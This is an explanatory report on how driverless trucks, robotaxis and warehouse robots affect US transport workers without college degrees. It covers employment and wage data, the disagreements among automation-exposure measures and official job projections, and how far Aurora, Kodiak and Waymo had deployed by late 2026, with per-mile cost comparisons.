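# Automation of transport work and its costs for workers without college degrees

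## Who works in transport, and what does it mean to automate their work?

Transport automation is the use of machines to do work that drivers, dockworkers and warehouse workers do now, such as steering a truck down a highway or moving pallets from a trailer to a shelf. Forklifts and container cranes replaced crews of workers decades ago. Driverless vehicles on public roads are newer, and companies now run them commercially for both freight and passengers. Most people who do transport work are non-college workers, meaning they have no four-year college degree. The debate is over whether they will lose their jobs, keep them at lower pay, or find other work that is as good.

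American employers had 13.7 million people in transport and material-moving occupations in May 2025, about one employee in eleven, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The group includes airline pilots and people who stock supermarket shelves, as well as 4.4 million motor vehicle drivers.

Counting by industry gives a smaller number because many transport workers are employed in other industries. Allard and Keller put employment in transportation and warehousing at 6.6 million in June 2024, or 5% of private-sector jobs, with warehouses the largest branch and trucking the next. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*, trucking companies employed 900,880 heavy-truck drivers in 2025. That is fewer than half of the national total. The rest drive for wholesalers, manufacturers, builders and others, so trucking companies'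 payrolls alone would not show whether automation is affecting their jobs.

### The main occupations

The employment and pay figures in this table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers. The union figures are the share of employees who work under a union contract, whether or not they belong to the union. They come from Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment*, a database that Barry Hirsch, David Macpherson and William Even compile from a survey of households.

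| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 | Median hourly pay | Schooling usually needed to start | Union coverage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 2,062,040 | $28.19 | Truck-driving school certificate | 10.3% (all truck drivers) |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 983,300 | $21.57 | High-school diploma | 10.3% (all truck drivers) |
| Taxi drivers (employees only) | 41,050 | $20.24 | None | 7.4% |
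| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 159,240 | $28.39 | High-school diploma | 42.1% |
| School bus drivers | 402,930 | $23.04 | High-school diploma | 27.2% |
| Rail workers | 107,550 | $37.90 | High-school diploma | 60–75%, depending on the job |
| Dock work: crane and tower operators, all industries | 42,890 | $32.73 | – | 28.1% |
| Warehouse and other hand movers of freight and stock | 2,950,280 | $19.35 | None | 14.2% |

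The federal survey does not count dockworkers separately, so the table uses crane operators as a proxy. They are a poor one, since crane operators also work on building sites. The count of warehouse workers is, if anything, too low. It excludes 2.8 million people who stock shelves and fill orders, many of them in shops, at a median wage of $17.95 an hour, and 774,000 who drive forklifts and similar machines.

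The schooling column shows what a newcomer needs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that workers may have more or less schooling than that. Data USA's *Bus drivers, transit and intercity*, which draws on Census data, counts about 189,000 drivers whose schooling ended with a high-school diploma, some college or a two-year degree. Data USA puts the whole workforce at 233,556, so roughly four in five drivers have no four-year degree, even before adding those who never finished high school. For heavy truck drivers, the College Board's *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* reproduces results from a government survey on the education the job needs. In those results, 80% of responses were a high-school diploma or less, nearly all the rest were a certificate, and none were a bachelor's degree.

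### The drivers who are not in the pay data

The taxi figure, 41,050, is low because the survey covers only people on a payroll. Ride-hail drivers, who carry passengers booked through apps such as Uber or Lyft, are usually independent contractors, so the survey leaves them out.

Other counts are far higher, and they differ from each other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* gives 204,200 taxi and ride-hail jobs in 2025, 86% of them held by self-employed people. The Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* gives 575,000 taxi drivers in the same year, fourteen times the payroll figure. That number comes from the government's household survey, which collects data from people instead of firms.

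Part of the gap may come from how drivers classify themselves. The Unionstats data for 2024 contain about 299,000 taxi drivers who described themselves as employees, several times more than employers report. This estimate is rough because it rests on 206 interviews. Many ride-hail drivers probably regard the app company as their employer, whatever their contract says. The household survey also classifies people by their main job, so it doesn't count a warehouse worker who drives for Lyft at weekends as a driver.

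The $20.24 an hour in the table covers only the small minority of drivers who work for taxi companies. It does not show what ride-hail drivers earn after paying for fuel, repairs and the car itself. If robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers) halved ride-hail incomes, the official wage series for taxi drivers might not change.

Owner-operators, the self-employed truckers who buy or lease their own trucks, leave a much smaller gap in the data than self-employed taxi drivers do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* estimates that self-employed drivers held 7% of the 2.2 million heavy-truck jobs in 2024, or about 156,000. The wage survey does count some owner-operators, because it includes salaried officers of incorporated firms, and a driver who has incorporated formally counts as one. The self-employed share is also 7% among light-truck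 drivers, according to the Bureau's *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers*, though people who deliver takeout in their own cars for an app don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The truck figures are therefore usable as they stand, unlike the taxi figures, which are close to useless for studying the drivers robotaxis compete with.

### Who the workers are

Most truck drivers are middle-aged men. Their median age was 46 in 2025, and 31% were 55 or older, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics household data. Bus drivers are older, with a median age of 53 in transit and 56 on school buses. Warehouse workers are younger, with a median age of 37 for hand freight movers and 34 for shelf stockers and order fillers. When a job disappears, a 62-year-old driver may retire, but a 50-year-old has fifteen working years left and has spent most of a career in a trade that is no longer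 in demand.

Few truck drivers are women. Among white drivers, who made up 59% of the occupation in 2023, 93% were men, according to Data USA's *Driver/sales workers & truck drivers*. Women are more common in jobs driving passengers, making up 18% of taxi drivers in 2024 and 35% of transit and intercity bus drivers.

Black and Hispanic workers hold a disproportionate share of these jobs. In 2025, 20% of transport and material moving workers were Black and 27% were Hispanic, compared with 13% and 20% of all employed people. According to Data USA's *Taxi drivers*, these shares were higher still among taxi drivers in 2024, when 24% were Black, 30% were Hispanic and 32% were white (the categories overlap because Hispanic drivers may be of any race).

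Many taxi and ride-hail drivers in big cities are also immigrants. The work appeals to newcomers in large part because it requires no diploma and little training, and they can start quickly and choose their hours. When robotaxis reached London in September 2026, The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) described the outlook as bleak for the city's nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers. Truck drivers are more dispersed, and losing the same number of trucking jobs would affect different people in different places.

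### Why a truck job matters to someone without a degree

The median heavy-truck driver earned $58,640 in 2025, 15% more than the $50,980 median for all occupations, including those of college graduates. Becoming a driver takes a few months of truck-driving school, a licence test and some weeks on the road with an experienced driver.

The most relevant comparison is between a driver's pay and the pay in jobs the driver could get instead. Eight of the ten largest occupations in the country pay below-average wages. The best paid of those eight, customer service, averages $46,590 a year, and fast-food work averages $32,150, compared with $59,710 for heavy-truck drivers. Moving freight by hand pays a median of $19.35 an hour, so a trucker who took that work would lose close to $9 an hour, or about $18,000 over a full-time year. A trucker who switched to delivery driving would lose less, $6.62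 an hour.

The truck figure may slightly overstate how well the job pays. It assumes a forty-hour week, or 2,080 hours a year, but federal rules let long-haul drivers (those who move freight between cities, often with nights away from home) drive up to 60 hours in seven days. Companies mostly pay by the mile, so drivers may earn little while they wait at a warehouse gate. The advantage over the national middle also disappears when drivers are compared only with full-time workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the typical full-time worker outside a union earned $1,174 a week in 2025, or about $61,000 a year. Truck driving is best described as a job with middling national pay that does not require a degree, and few such occupations have two million workers.

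A driver who loses the $9 is also not worse off by the full amount, because some of it makes up for weeks away from home and for danger. Accidents and other injuries killed 578 people in the trucking industry in 2024, and heavy-truck drivers have one of the highest death rates of any occupation. A driver who takes a local job at lower pay gets more evenings at home in return, though their value will vary a good deal from one driver to the next.

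### Driver assistance and driverless vehicles

SAE International, an engineers' standards body, defines the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. One step on the scale matters more for jobs than the others.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 vehicle can either hold its lane or keep its distance from the car in front, and a Level 2 vehicle can do both at once. At both levels the human is still the driver and must watch the road the whole time, so a Level 2 system makes a trucker's work easier but doesn't replace the trucker. At Level 3 the system does the driving in certain conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when an alarm sounds, so an employer still has to pay someone to sit in the vehicle.

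A Level 4 vehicle drives itself, with no human driver, within set routes and conditions, such as particular highways in dry weather or a mapped part of a city. If something goes wrong, it must bring itself to a safe stop without human help. "Driverless" trucks and robotaxis in commercial service operate at Level 4. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself on any road in any conditions a human could manage.

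The limits in the definition of Level 4 have large economic effects. A truck that can drive itself only on the highway needs someone to bring the trailer to the highway. One answer is the transfer hub, a yard beside the road where a local driver hands over the trailer to a driverless truck, and another driver collects it at the far end. How much work is left for people depends on how far the permitted routes extend, and companies extend them as the software improves.

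The SAE scale applies only to road vehicles. Metro railways have a separate scale, on which unattended trains are the highest level. Warehouses and docks have no equivalent and are automated one machine at a time, for example with robots that bring shelves to pickers or cranes that operators control from a desk instead of the cab.

### Terms for the cost to workers

**Exposure** is the share of an occupation's tasks that a given technology could do, and it depends heavily on whether one counts duties or hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics profile of heavy-truck drivers lists eight duties, including driving long distances, obeying traffic laws, securing cargo and inspecting the trailer. A driverless truck does the first two, a quarter of the list. Measured by time, the exposed share could be most of the job, because the rules allow up to 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour shift, or 79%. Neither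 figure is a forecast of job loss, and rankings of occupations by exposure have the same limitations.

**Displacement** is the loss of a job, or of tasks within it, because a machine now does the work. If a carrier moves its Dallas–Houston freight to driverless trucks, the drivers it lays off are displaced. Drivers who stay but lose the highway miles and do local runs from the hub are also displaced. For ride-hail drivers, displacement takes the form of longer waits between trips rather than layoffs, and it can be extensive before anyone officially loses a job.

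**Incidence** is who ends up bearing a cost or receiving a gain once prices, pay and employment have adjusted. Suppose a driverless truck saves a hypothetical $300 on a haul. The carrier may keep the money as profit, or competition may force it to charge the shipper less, in which case some of the saving may reach shoppers. The maker of the driving system may take most of the saving in fees. Workers whose own jobs have not been automated can also bear part of the cost. For example, displaced long-haul drivers who apply for local delivery jobs can push down pay for existing delivery drivers.

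A **wage premium** is pay above what the same worker could earn in the next best job, for example because of a union contract. Median hourly pay is $28.39 for transit and intercity bus drivers, $23.04 for school bus drivers, and $17.93 for shuttle drivers and chauffeurs. Union coverage in these groups is 42%, 27% and 10%, respectively. The $10 gap between the top and bottom is not all premium, since city bus drivers need a commercial licence and wages are generally higher in big cities. Nationally, union members earn about 20% more per week than other full-time workers, but that gap is not all premium either, because the two groups also differ in occupation, age and region. An incumbent (someone already in the job when the technology arrives) can lose whatever premium the job paid even if they find other work the next week, and unemployment figures don't measure that loss.

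## Which transport occupations are most exposed to automation?

Long-haul truck driving and ride-hail driving are the most exposed transport jobs, because driving fills most of the working day and driverless vehicles can now do it on some roads. Published exposure scores often differ from this assessment. Some researchers have ranked drivers near the top of the list of jobs machines could take over and others near the bottom, mostly because they had different machines in mind.

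### Why the measures disagree about drivers

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers of any kind might be able to do. Working with machine-learning researchers, they labelled a sample of occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using job features such as the dexterity, originality or persuasion required, and used it to score all the other occupations. Driving jobs came out as highly automatable because Frey and Osborne took into account the self-driving cars that companies were already testing. Each score is the probability that a whole occupation could be automated at some point, with no firm date.

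A second group of measures covers exposure to language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in an occupation. In one version of their measure, a task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. Steering a truck scores 0, however good self-driving systems become, because a language model doesn't help with it.

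The result can be odd for heavy-truck drivers, who have eight official duties. Suppose a language model could halve the time they spend on the hours log and, with extra software, on two kinds of report to the office. If the duties are weighted equally and those that need extra software count half, the score is (1 + ½ + ½) ÷ 8, or 25%. A driverless truck would get the same score, even though it would remove the driver from the cab and the language model would only save some typing.

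Exposure scores differ especially widely for forklift drivers. Slides from the Chicago Fed, one of the US central bank's regional branches, compare Frey and Osborne's scores with a measure that Microsoft researchers built from conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. Operators of forklifts and similar machines score 93% on the first and 1% on the second. Their employment rose by 28% between 2019 and 2024, so the 93% would have been a very poor short-term forecast. The 1% is also a poor guide to whether a warehouse will buy self-driving forklifts, because it is based on chatbot use.

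The choice of measure also changes which workers seem to be at risk. The Pew Research Center found that in 2022, half of workers without a high-school diploma were in the jobs least exposed to AI, compared with a third of those with only a diploma and 7% of those with a bachelor's degree or more. Pew's measure is a reasonable guide to who might use a chatbot at work, but it does a poor job of identifying workers who compete with driverless trucks.

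### The federal exposure categories of 2026

In August 2026 the US government published its own ranking, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It combines five outside sources. Three are theoretical, meaning they compare what AI can do with what a job involves:

- Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities that jobs require.
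- Eloundou and colleagues supplied the task ratings described above.
- Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the same framework but had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate the tasks.

The other two are based on observed use of AI. Anthropic matched work done with its Claude models to occupational tasks, and Microsoft did something similar with Copilot.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the five sources on one scale by converting each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. For each occupation, it took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and, separately, across the two sources on use. A clustering algorithm then used these two medians to sort the occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. Some sources did not cover every occupation, so the Bureau estimated 211 of the 4,155 scores from the other data.

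A ranking built this way should put most driving and freight-moving jobs in or near the low group. People don't use Claude to steer trucks or lift pallets, so the two sources on use contain almost no data on this work. Two of the theoretical sources cover only language models, and the third covers AI more broadly but dates from 2020. The very high group holds 206 of 831 occupations, and TechInformed, a trade publication, gives customer service representatives and web developers as examples. A trucking company's customer service representatives are therefore likely to rank above its drivers.

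The Bureau acknowledges these limits and warns that a low category does not mean an occupation is "safe from future technological change". The categories do not forecast jobs, pay or productivity, estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI, or distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. They are also relative, so an occupation can move down the ranking because others moved up. The theoretical sources are based on AI as it stood no later than mid-2023, a long time ago for this technology. The biggest problem for transport workers is that the ranking leaves out self-driving systems almost entirely, so it is not good evidence that a trucker's job is secure.

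All five sources share another limitation with every score of this type, which is that they treat a job as separate tasks and ignore how those tasks depend on each other. If a machine can do 90% of a job but the remaining 10% has to happen on board, the employer still needs someone in the vehicle.

### A long-haul driver's week, task by task

The hours in the table below are illustrative, not survey data, and assume a driver who is on duty for 60 hours and mostly carries ordinary freight in a closed trailer.

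| Task | Hours | Can a driverless truck do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 42 | Yes, on mapped routes and in suitable weather |
| City driving | 5 | Partly, mainly on mapped streets near the highway |
| Backing into docks, coupling trailers | 2 | Rarely; a person usually does it |
| Inspecting truck and trailer | 3 | No, though sensors catch some faults |
| Securing the load, waiting at warehouses | 5 | No for securing; waiting no longer costs a driver's time |
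| Paperwork and logs | 2 | Mostly, and the log of driving hours is no longer needed |
| Dealing with customers and dispatchers | 1 | Partly, through messages and tracking software |

Highway driving is one of the seven tasks listed but takes up 70% of the hours. Hours measure exposure better than the number of tasks does, because they are closer to what the carrier saves.

Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, then economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, made the best-known case for judging a job's exposure to automation by its tasks in *Truck-Driving Jobs: Are They Headed for Rapid Elimination?* (2020). They argued that truckers do much besides driving, that employers will still need that other work, and that long-haul routes are far easier to automate than local ones. They also thought popular accounts exaggerated how many drivers were at risk.

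Someone still has to inspect an automated truck's brakes and strap down its load, but it doesn't have to be the person who would have driven it. Suppose ten long-haul drivers do 180 hours a week of work other than highway driving. If a carrier could move all of that work to terminals and transfer hubs, three people working the same 60-hour weeks as the drivers could do it. The real number would be higher, because each handover at a hub creates extra work and local trips don't divide evenly among workers. Even so, it would take a lot of extra work to keep all ten people busy.

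Driving jobs are harder to automate when they involve tasks in the middle of a trip. A flatbed driver has to stop and check the straps, and a driver with a blown tyre has to put out warnings and arrange a repair. A carrier running driverless trucks needs crews it can send out to do this work, which is practical on a busy route with many trucks but expensive on a remote one. Drivers who haul general freight in closed trailers are therefore more exposed than those who haul flatbed, livestock or oversized loads, though they all share one occupational code and get the same exposure score.

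### The occupations in order

This ranking, from most to least exposed, is a judgement. It is based on how much of workers' paid time machines could take over, adjusted for how widely the technology could be used and how much an employer would gain by using it.

1. **Long-haul truck drivers.** They spend most of their hours on highways, which have few junctions and almost no pedestrians, and one interstate is much like another. The legal limits on driving hours also stop mattering, so a driverless truck can cover more miles a day.

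2. **Taxi and ride-hail drivers.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists eight duties for them, and a robotaxi with an app can do four: driving, picking up the passenger, collecting the fare and recording the miles. Depot workers can clean and maintain the car. Luggage and wheelchair lifts are harder, and some passengers will simply go without help. On hours alone, this group would come first, because no human has to take over at either end of the trip. It comes second because city streets vary more than highways do and operators expand one city at a time, leaving drivers in small towns with no robotaxis to compete with for now.

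3. **Yard and port vehicle operators.** They work on private land at low speeds and repeat the same short moves all day. The Bureau's table of factors affecting occupations, part of its 2024–34 projections, points to port automation as a reason for needing relatively fewer crane operators. People still connect brake lines and lash containers, and a union contract can keep a machine out of a port that could technically use it.

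4. **Warehouse workers.** Forklift drivers are more exposed than people who pick items by hand, since moving a pallet along a flat floor is much easier for a machine than gripping a soft or oddly shaped object. Forecasters disagree about how soon robots will do the handling. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page on a site that collects forecasts, Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoid robots experimental and points to their cost, slowness and poor dexterity. Another forecaster there expects real effects soon. Yann Riviere adds a practical objection: replacing seven million workers would take a very large number of robots.

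5. **Local delivery drivers.** Driving is only part of the job, since the driver leaves the van at every stop to carry a parcel to a door. A driverless van would still need a robot or a person to make the last few metres, or a customer willing to come out to the kerb.

6. **Bus drivers.** The driving itself is about as exposed as a taxi driver's. But bus drivers also help passengers in wheelchairs, deal with disorder and, on school buses, look after children. The wage is spread over many passengers too, so removing the driver saves less per trip than it does in a taxi.

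7. **Rail crews.** On technical grounds they belong much higher. A train doesn't need steering, some metros already run with no staff on board, and Frey and Osborne rated locomotive engineers as highly automatable. Freight crews come last because one or two people already move an entire train. Their wages are a small part of the cost of each ton, and someone has to walk the train when it breaks down far from a road.

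The top and bottom of this list are debatable, and a ranking based only on technical feasibility would look different. An occupation's position on the list is also a poor guide to when automation will reach it. Mines have been buying driverless haul trucks for years because they own the roads, while truck drivers on public highways have only begun to face driverless trucks.

### Why the official projections still show growth

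The US government expects more driving jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of taxi and ride-hail drivers will grow by 12%, or 23,500 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, and that employment of all motor vehicle operators will grow by 5%. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) puts growth in total US employment at 3.5%. Earlier editions projected slower growth for some other transport jobs. For example, the bureau's *Bus Drivers* gave 1% growth for 2024–34.

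Rising demand accounts for most of the expected job growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects online shopping to produce more shipments, which would raise employment in transportation and warehousing by 3.1%. It also expects more demand for ride-hail drivers, and an older population will need more rides to medical appointments.

The Bureau's projections account for automation unevenly. In its table of factors, the Bureau expects robots to reduce the share of hand movers in warehouses and delivery firms, and automated guided vehicles to reduce the share of forklift drivers. For heavy-truck drivers, the table lists driverless vehicles as a factor only in mining and quarrying, and it has no automation entry for taxi drivers or train crews. The projected growth in driving jobs therefore leaves out the technology most likely to reduce them.

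This follows from how the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes its forecasts. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) assumes full employment in the final year, which leaves out recessions. It also assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace, and acknowledges that the methods "are not designed to account for rapid change". For the 2025–35 projections, the Bureau describes its adjustments for new technology as generally conservative, made, for example, when there is convincing evidence of a lasting shift.

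Some companies use the Bureau's projections as evidence about driverless trucks. Torc, which develops these trucks, cites them in *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) to argue that drivers will not be replaced. This argument is circular because the projections assume no rapid change in technology, so they can't show that such a change would do no harm.

The assumption is easier to defend. The Bureau's economists note that displacement has usually taken longer than technologists expected, and trucking since 2013 is a good example. A driver who left the trade that year after reading Frey and Osborne would have given up more than a decade of work. But the technology was a prototype then and is now a commercial service, so the past decade may be a poor guide to the next one.

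### How an earlier projection has done

This table compares the projections for 2022–32 with the first three years of results. The 2022 figures and old projections come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 edition. The 2025 figures and new projections come from the bureau's profile of taxi drivers and its *Hand Laborers and Material Movers*.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2022 | Projected change, 2022–32 | Jobs, 2025 | Actual change, 2022–25 | New projection, 2025–35 |
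|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and ride-hail drivers | 177,300 | +20.6% | 204,200 | +15.2% | +12% |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 218,400 | +8.0% | 251,500 | +15.2% | +7% |
| Hand movers of freight and stock | 2,988,500 | +5.3% | 2,940,300 | −1.6% | +2% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,851,600 | +6.3% | 2,804,300 | −1.7% | +9% |
| Hand packers | 659,600 | −1.0% | 555,500 | −15.8% | −5% |
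| Machine feeders | 51,500 | +5.5% | 41,800 | −18.8% | −13% |

Employment in passenger driving is higher than the Bureau forecast, while employment in the warehouse, shop and factory jobs is lower. In the most striking case, the Bureau expected hand packers to lose 1% of their jobs in ten years, but they lost 16% in three. It also expected machine feeders, who load and unload production machines, to gain jobs, but now expects a steep fall.

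Some of this reflects the pandemic, since ride-hailing was still recovering in 2022 while warehouses were unusually busy. Kingston's *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs* reports that warehouse employment peaked at 1,939,300 in March 2022 and had fallen by more than 5% by the end of 2025. A drop of that size could account for the small losses among hand movers and stockers, but packers lost about three times as much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics links the weak outlook for packers to new packaging technology and to self-checkout, which reduces the need for people to bag groceries. This doesn't prove that machines caused the fall, but it does suggest that the projections can miss a quick decline in routine manual work, even in occupations where forecasters were already watching for automation.

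The wider transportation and warehousing sector also lost 104,000 jobs between December 2024 and December 2025, Kingston reported, although a preliminary estimate had shown a small gain. There were too few driverless trucks to explain a loss that large, and one weak year is little guide to employment in 2035. Payroll employment in transit and ground passenger transport rose from 490,300 in June 2026 to a preliminary 500,800 in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but those figures leave out most ride-hail drivers.

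### How little automation would cancel the growth

A rough calculation shows how much the projected growth in driving jobs depends on leaving out driverless vehicles. It assumes that driving work grows as the Bureau expects and that each driver does the same amount as before. If driverless vehicles take a share *s* of the work, employment is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*), where *g* is the projected growth. Employment stays flat when *s* equals *g* ÷ (1 + *g*).

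Employment of taxi and ride-hail drivers is projected to grow 11.5%, and robotaxis would cancel that growth by taking about 10% of the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 4% growth for heavy-truck drivers from 2022 to 2032, which driverless trucks would cancel by taking less than 4% of the work. Cheaper rides or freight would raise these thresholds somewhat, because people would travel and ship more, but a moderate rollout could still cause employment in either occupation to shrink.

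Carriers could cut many jobs without mass layoffs by hiring fewer new drivers. The same edition projected about 241,200 openings a year for heavy-truck drivers, equal to 11% of that workforce, and many would come from drivers retiring or moving to other work. The first people to lose out would be those who would otherwise have entered the trade. Current drivers would be hit harder if the change came quickly or was concentrated on a few routes.

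Forecasters who allow for fast progress in AI are more pessimistic about overall employment, but mostly because of jobs outside transport. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put the expected fall in US employment at about 3% by 2035, and the median forecast on the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has since reached 4%. In the first round, forecasters expected the most AI-exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. If drivers count as "least exposed" only because the exposure index leaves out driverless vehicles, the growth forecast is too optimistic for them.

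## How far had driverless transport spread by late 2026, and what does it cost?

By late 2026, driverless trucks did far less than 4% of trucking work, the share that would cancel the projected growth in truck drivers' jobs. Aurora Innovation, which runs driverless trucks on highways in the Southwest, was aiming for 200 by the end of the year, compared with the country's two million heavy-truck drivers. Robotaxis had spread much further. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, was giving about 51,000 rides a day in California alone. The difference is partly due to cost, since a robotaxi saves most of a driver's pay, while a driverless truck, at Aurora's announced prices, probably saves a carrier a few cents a mile on long routes and may lose money on short ones.

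### Trucks

Aurora started commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston on May 1, 2025. When it added night runs that summer, it had three trucks and 20,000 driverless miles, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments*. It had five trucks in October (Transport Topics, *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, 2025). Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported a total of more than 250,000 driverless miles in January 2026, and Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) reported 440,000 in June.

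That is very little freight. On a call transcribed in AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Aurora Innovation Inc Earnings Call* (2025), Aurora said its busiest truck had driven nearly 18,000 miles in one month, about double the industry average. At that average, an ordinary truck would cover about 108,000 miles a year. Aurora's whole fleet took fourteen months to drive as far as four ordinary trucks would in twelve.

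Most of those miles also saved no labour. The truck maker Paccar had asked Aurora to keep an observer in the cab because some of the truck's parts were prototypes, according to Trucking Dive (2025). The observer didn't drive but still had to be paid. Aurora's first trucks built to run without an observer, from a different maker, entered service in July 2026.

The network then had ten routes, according to Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026). That figure probably counts each direction separately, since Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) lists only five pairs of cities: Dallas–Houston, Fort Worth–El Paso, El Paso–Phoenix, Fort Worth–Phoenix and Laredo–Dallas.

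In its July results, Aurora (2026) said customers had already taken up all the capacity of the 200 trucks it planned to have running by year-end. Roush, which fits the self-driving equipment, was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. Three months at that rate would yield 250 trucks, so the target left little room for delay. The largest customer plan is from Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier that intends to put 500 Aurora trucks on the road in 2027 and 2028. The plan is based on an April memorandum of understanding, and Aurora warns investors that such intentions may not become binding orders.

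Kodiak AI, a developer of self-driving trucks, had 35 running with nobody in the cab at the end of June 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Kodiak AI (2025) had reported ten the previous September, all at Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil wells and has committed to 100 trucks. These trucks work in the Permian Basin oilfields of Texas and New Mexico, on what MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO* describes as private roads, so their work is closer to that of driverless haul trucks in mines than to long-haul freight.

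Kodiak plans to start driverless highway service by the end of 2026. It tracks its progress by how much of its safety case (the claims and evidence that the truck can operate safely) is complete, which it put at 84% in February and 93% in August. At that pace, the last 7 points would take until January 2027, but Kodiak says it has scheduled the remaining work to finish in time.

Volvo already hauls freight for paying customers with trucks that use Aurora's system, but it doesn't plan to run them without a human on board until the first quarter of 2027. Smaller developers in the market include Waabi, Bot Auto and Gatik. Gatik specialises in short, fixed routes between warehouses and shops. Even several hundred more driverless trucks from these companies would make little difference nationally.

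### Robotaxis and warehouse robots

Waymo operated in ten US metropolitan areas by September 2026 (Fong, 2026, *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*). The best figures come from California, where companies must report their rides to the state regulator. There were 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, a rate that would cover Aurora's first 440,000 miles in about thirty hours.

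Growth has been uneven, however. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's. It averaged 357,000 rides a week in September, only 8% above the April peak. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the company is still adding territory and plans a fleet of 20,000 vehicles. In August the regulator approved service in 18 California counties, whereas Waymo had previously reported on five.

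Two American competitors, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, began carrying passengers in 2025. Tesla started in Austin, at first with an employee in the front seat, and Zoox started in Las Vegas. The Chinese company Baidu is trying to enter Europe. It has been testing in London since July 2026 with safety operators on board and hopes to begin driverless tests there in 2027. It plans to use tens of vehicles over two years, which is no immediate threat to London's 105,000 private-hire drivers.

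Warehouse robots spread much earlier than driverless trucks or robotaxis. A company can run them in its own building without a road permit and can keep people out of their way. Amazon, the best-known user, announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. Many of these machines carry shelves or containers to workers who still pick out the items by hand. Each one does only part of a job, so the number of robots doesn't show how many jobs were lost.

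### The share of the work

Aurora expects its 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year at $2 or more a mile, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's results. At that price, each truck would drive up to 200,000 miles a year, nearly twice as far as an ordinary truck. The fleet would do the work of about 400 drivers, or one in every 5,000 US heavy-truck drivers.

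By a similar estimate, Waymo's robotaxi rides in California in September equalled the work of some 9,500 drivers. This assumes about 38 trips per driver per week, the average for Uber drivers in electric cars worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Dnistran (2026) reported in *A Record Number Of Uber Miles Are Happening In EVs* that more than 424,000 of these drivers completed 207.4 million trips that quarter.

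This comparison is rough, because many Uber drivers work only a few hours and some Waymo passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. But 9,500 is nearly 5% of the 204,200 taxi and ride-hail jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts nationally, or a little under 2% of the 575,000 taxi drivers in the household survey. Both shares are at least eighty times the share in trucking, even though the 9,500 figure comes from a single state.

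The share must be far higher locally, since nearly all those rides took place in five counties until August. California withholds the counts for neighbourhoods, so the regulator's data don't show Waymo's market share in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

### What a driverless mile costs

Aurora sells driverless trucking in two ways. In the full service, which costs $2 or more a mile, Aurora controls the truck and carries the insurance. In the subscription, the customer buys and manages the truck and pays Aurora $0.85 or more a mile for the driving system and related services. Aurora wants to start moving customers to the subscription in 2027. The subscription price is the one comparable to a driver's pay.

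A human driver costs about $1.00 a mile. A driver who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks at the median wage of $28.19 an hour earns $84,570, or 78 cents a mile over 108,000 miles. If benefits add a quarter to wages, the total is 98 cents a mile.

On those numbers, the subscription saves 15 cents a mile. The carrier gains more than that because the truck doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest. Fort Worth to Phoenix takes over 15 hours of driving, and a human must rest for ten hours after driving for 11. A driverless truck arrives the same day and can start back, which spreads the yearly cost of owning it over more miles.

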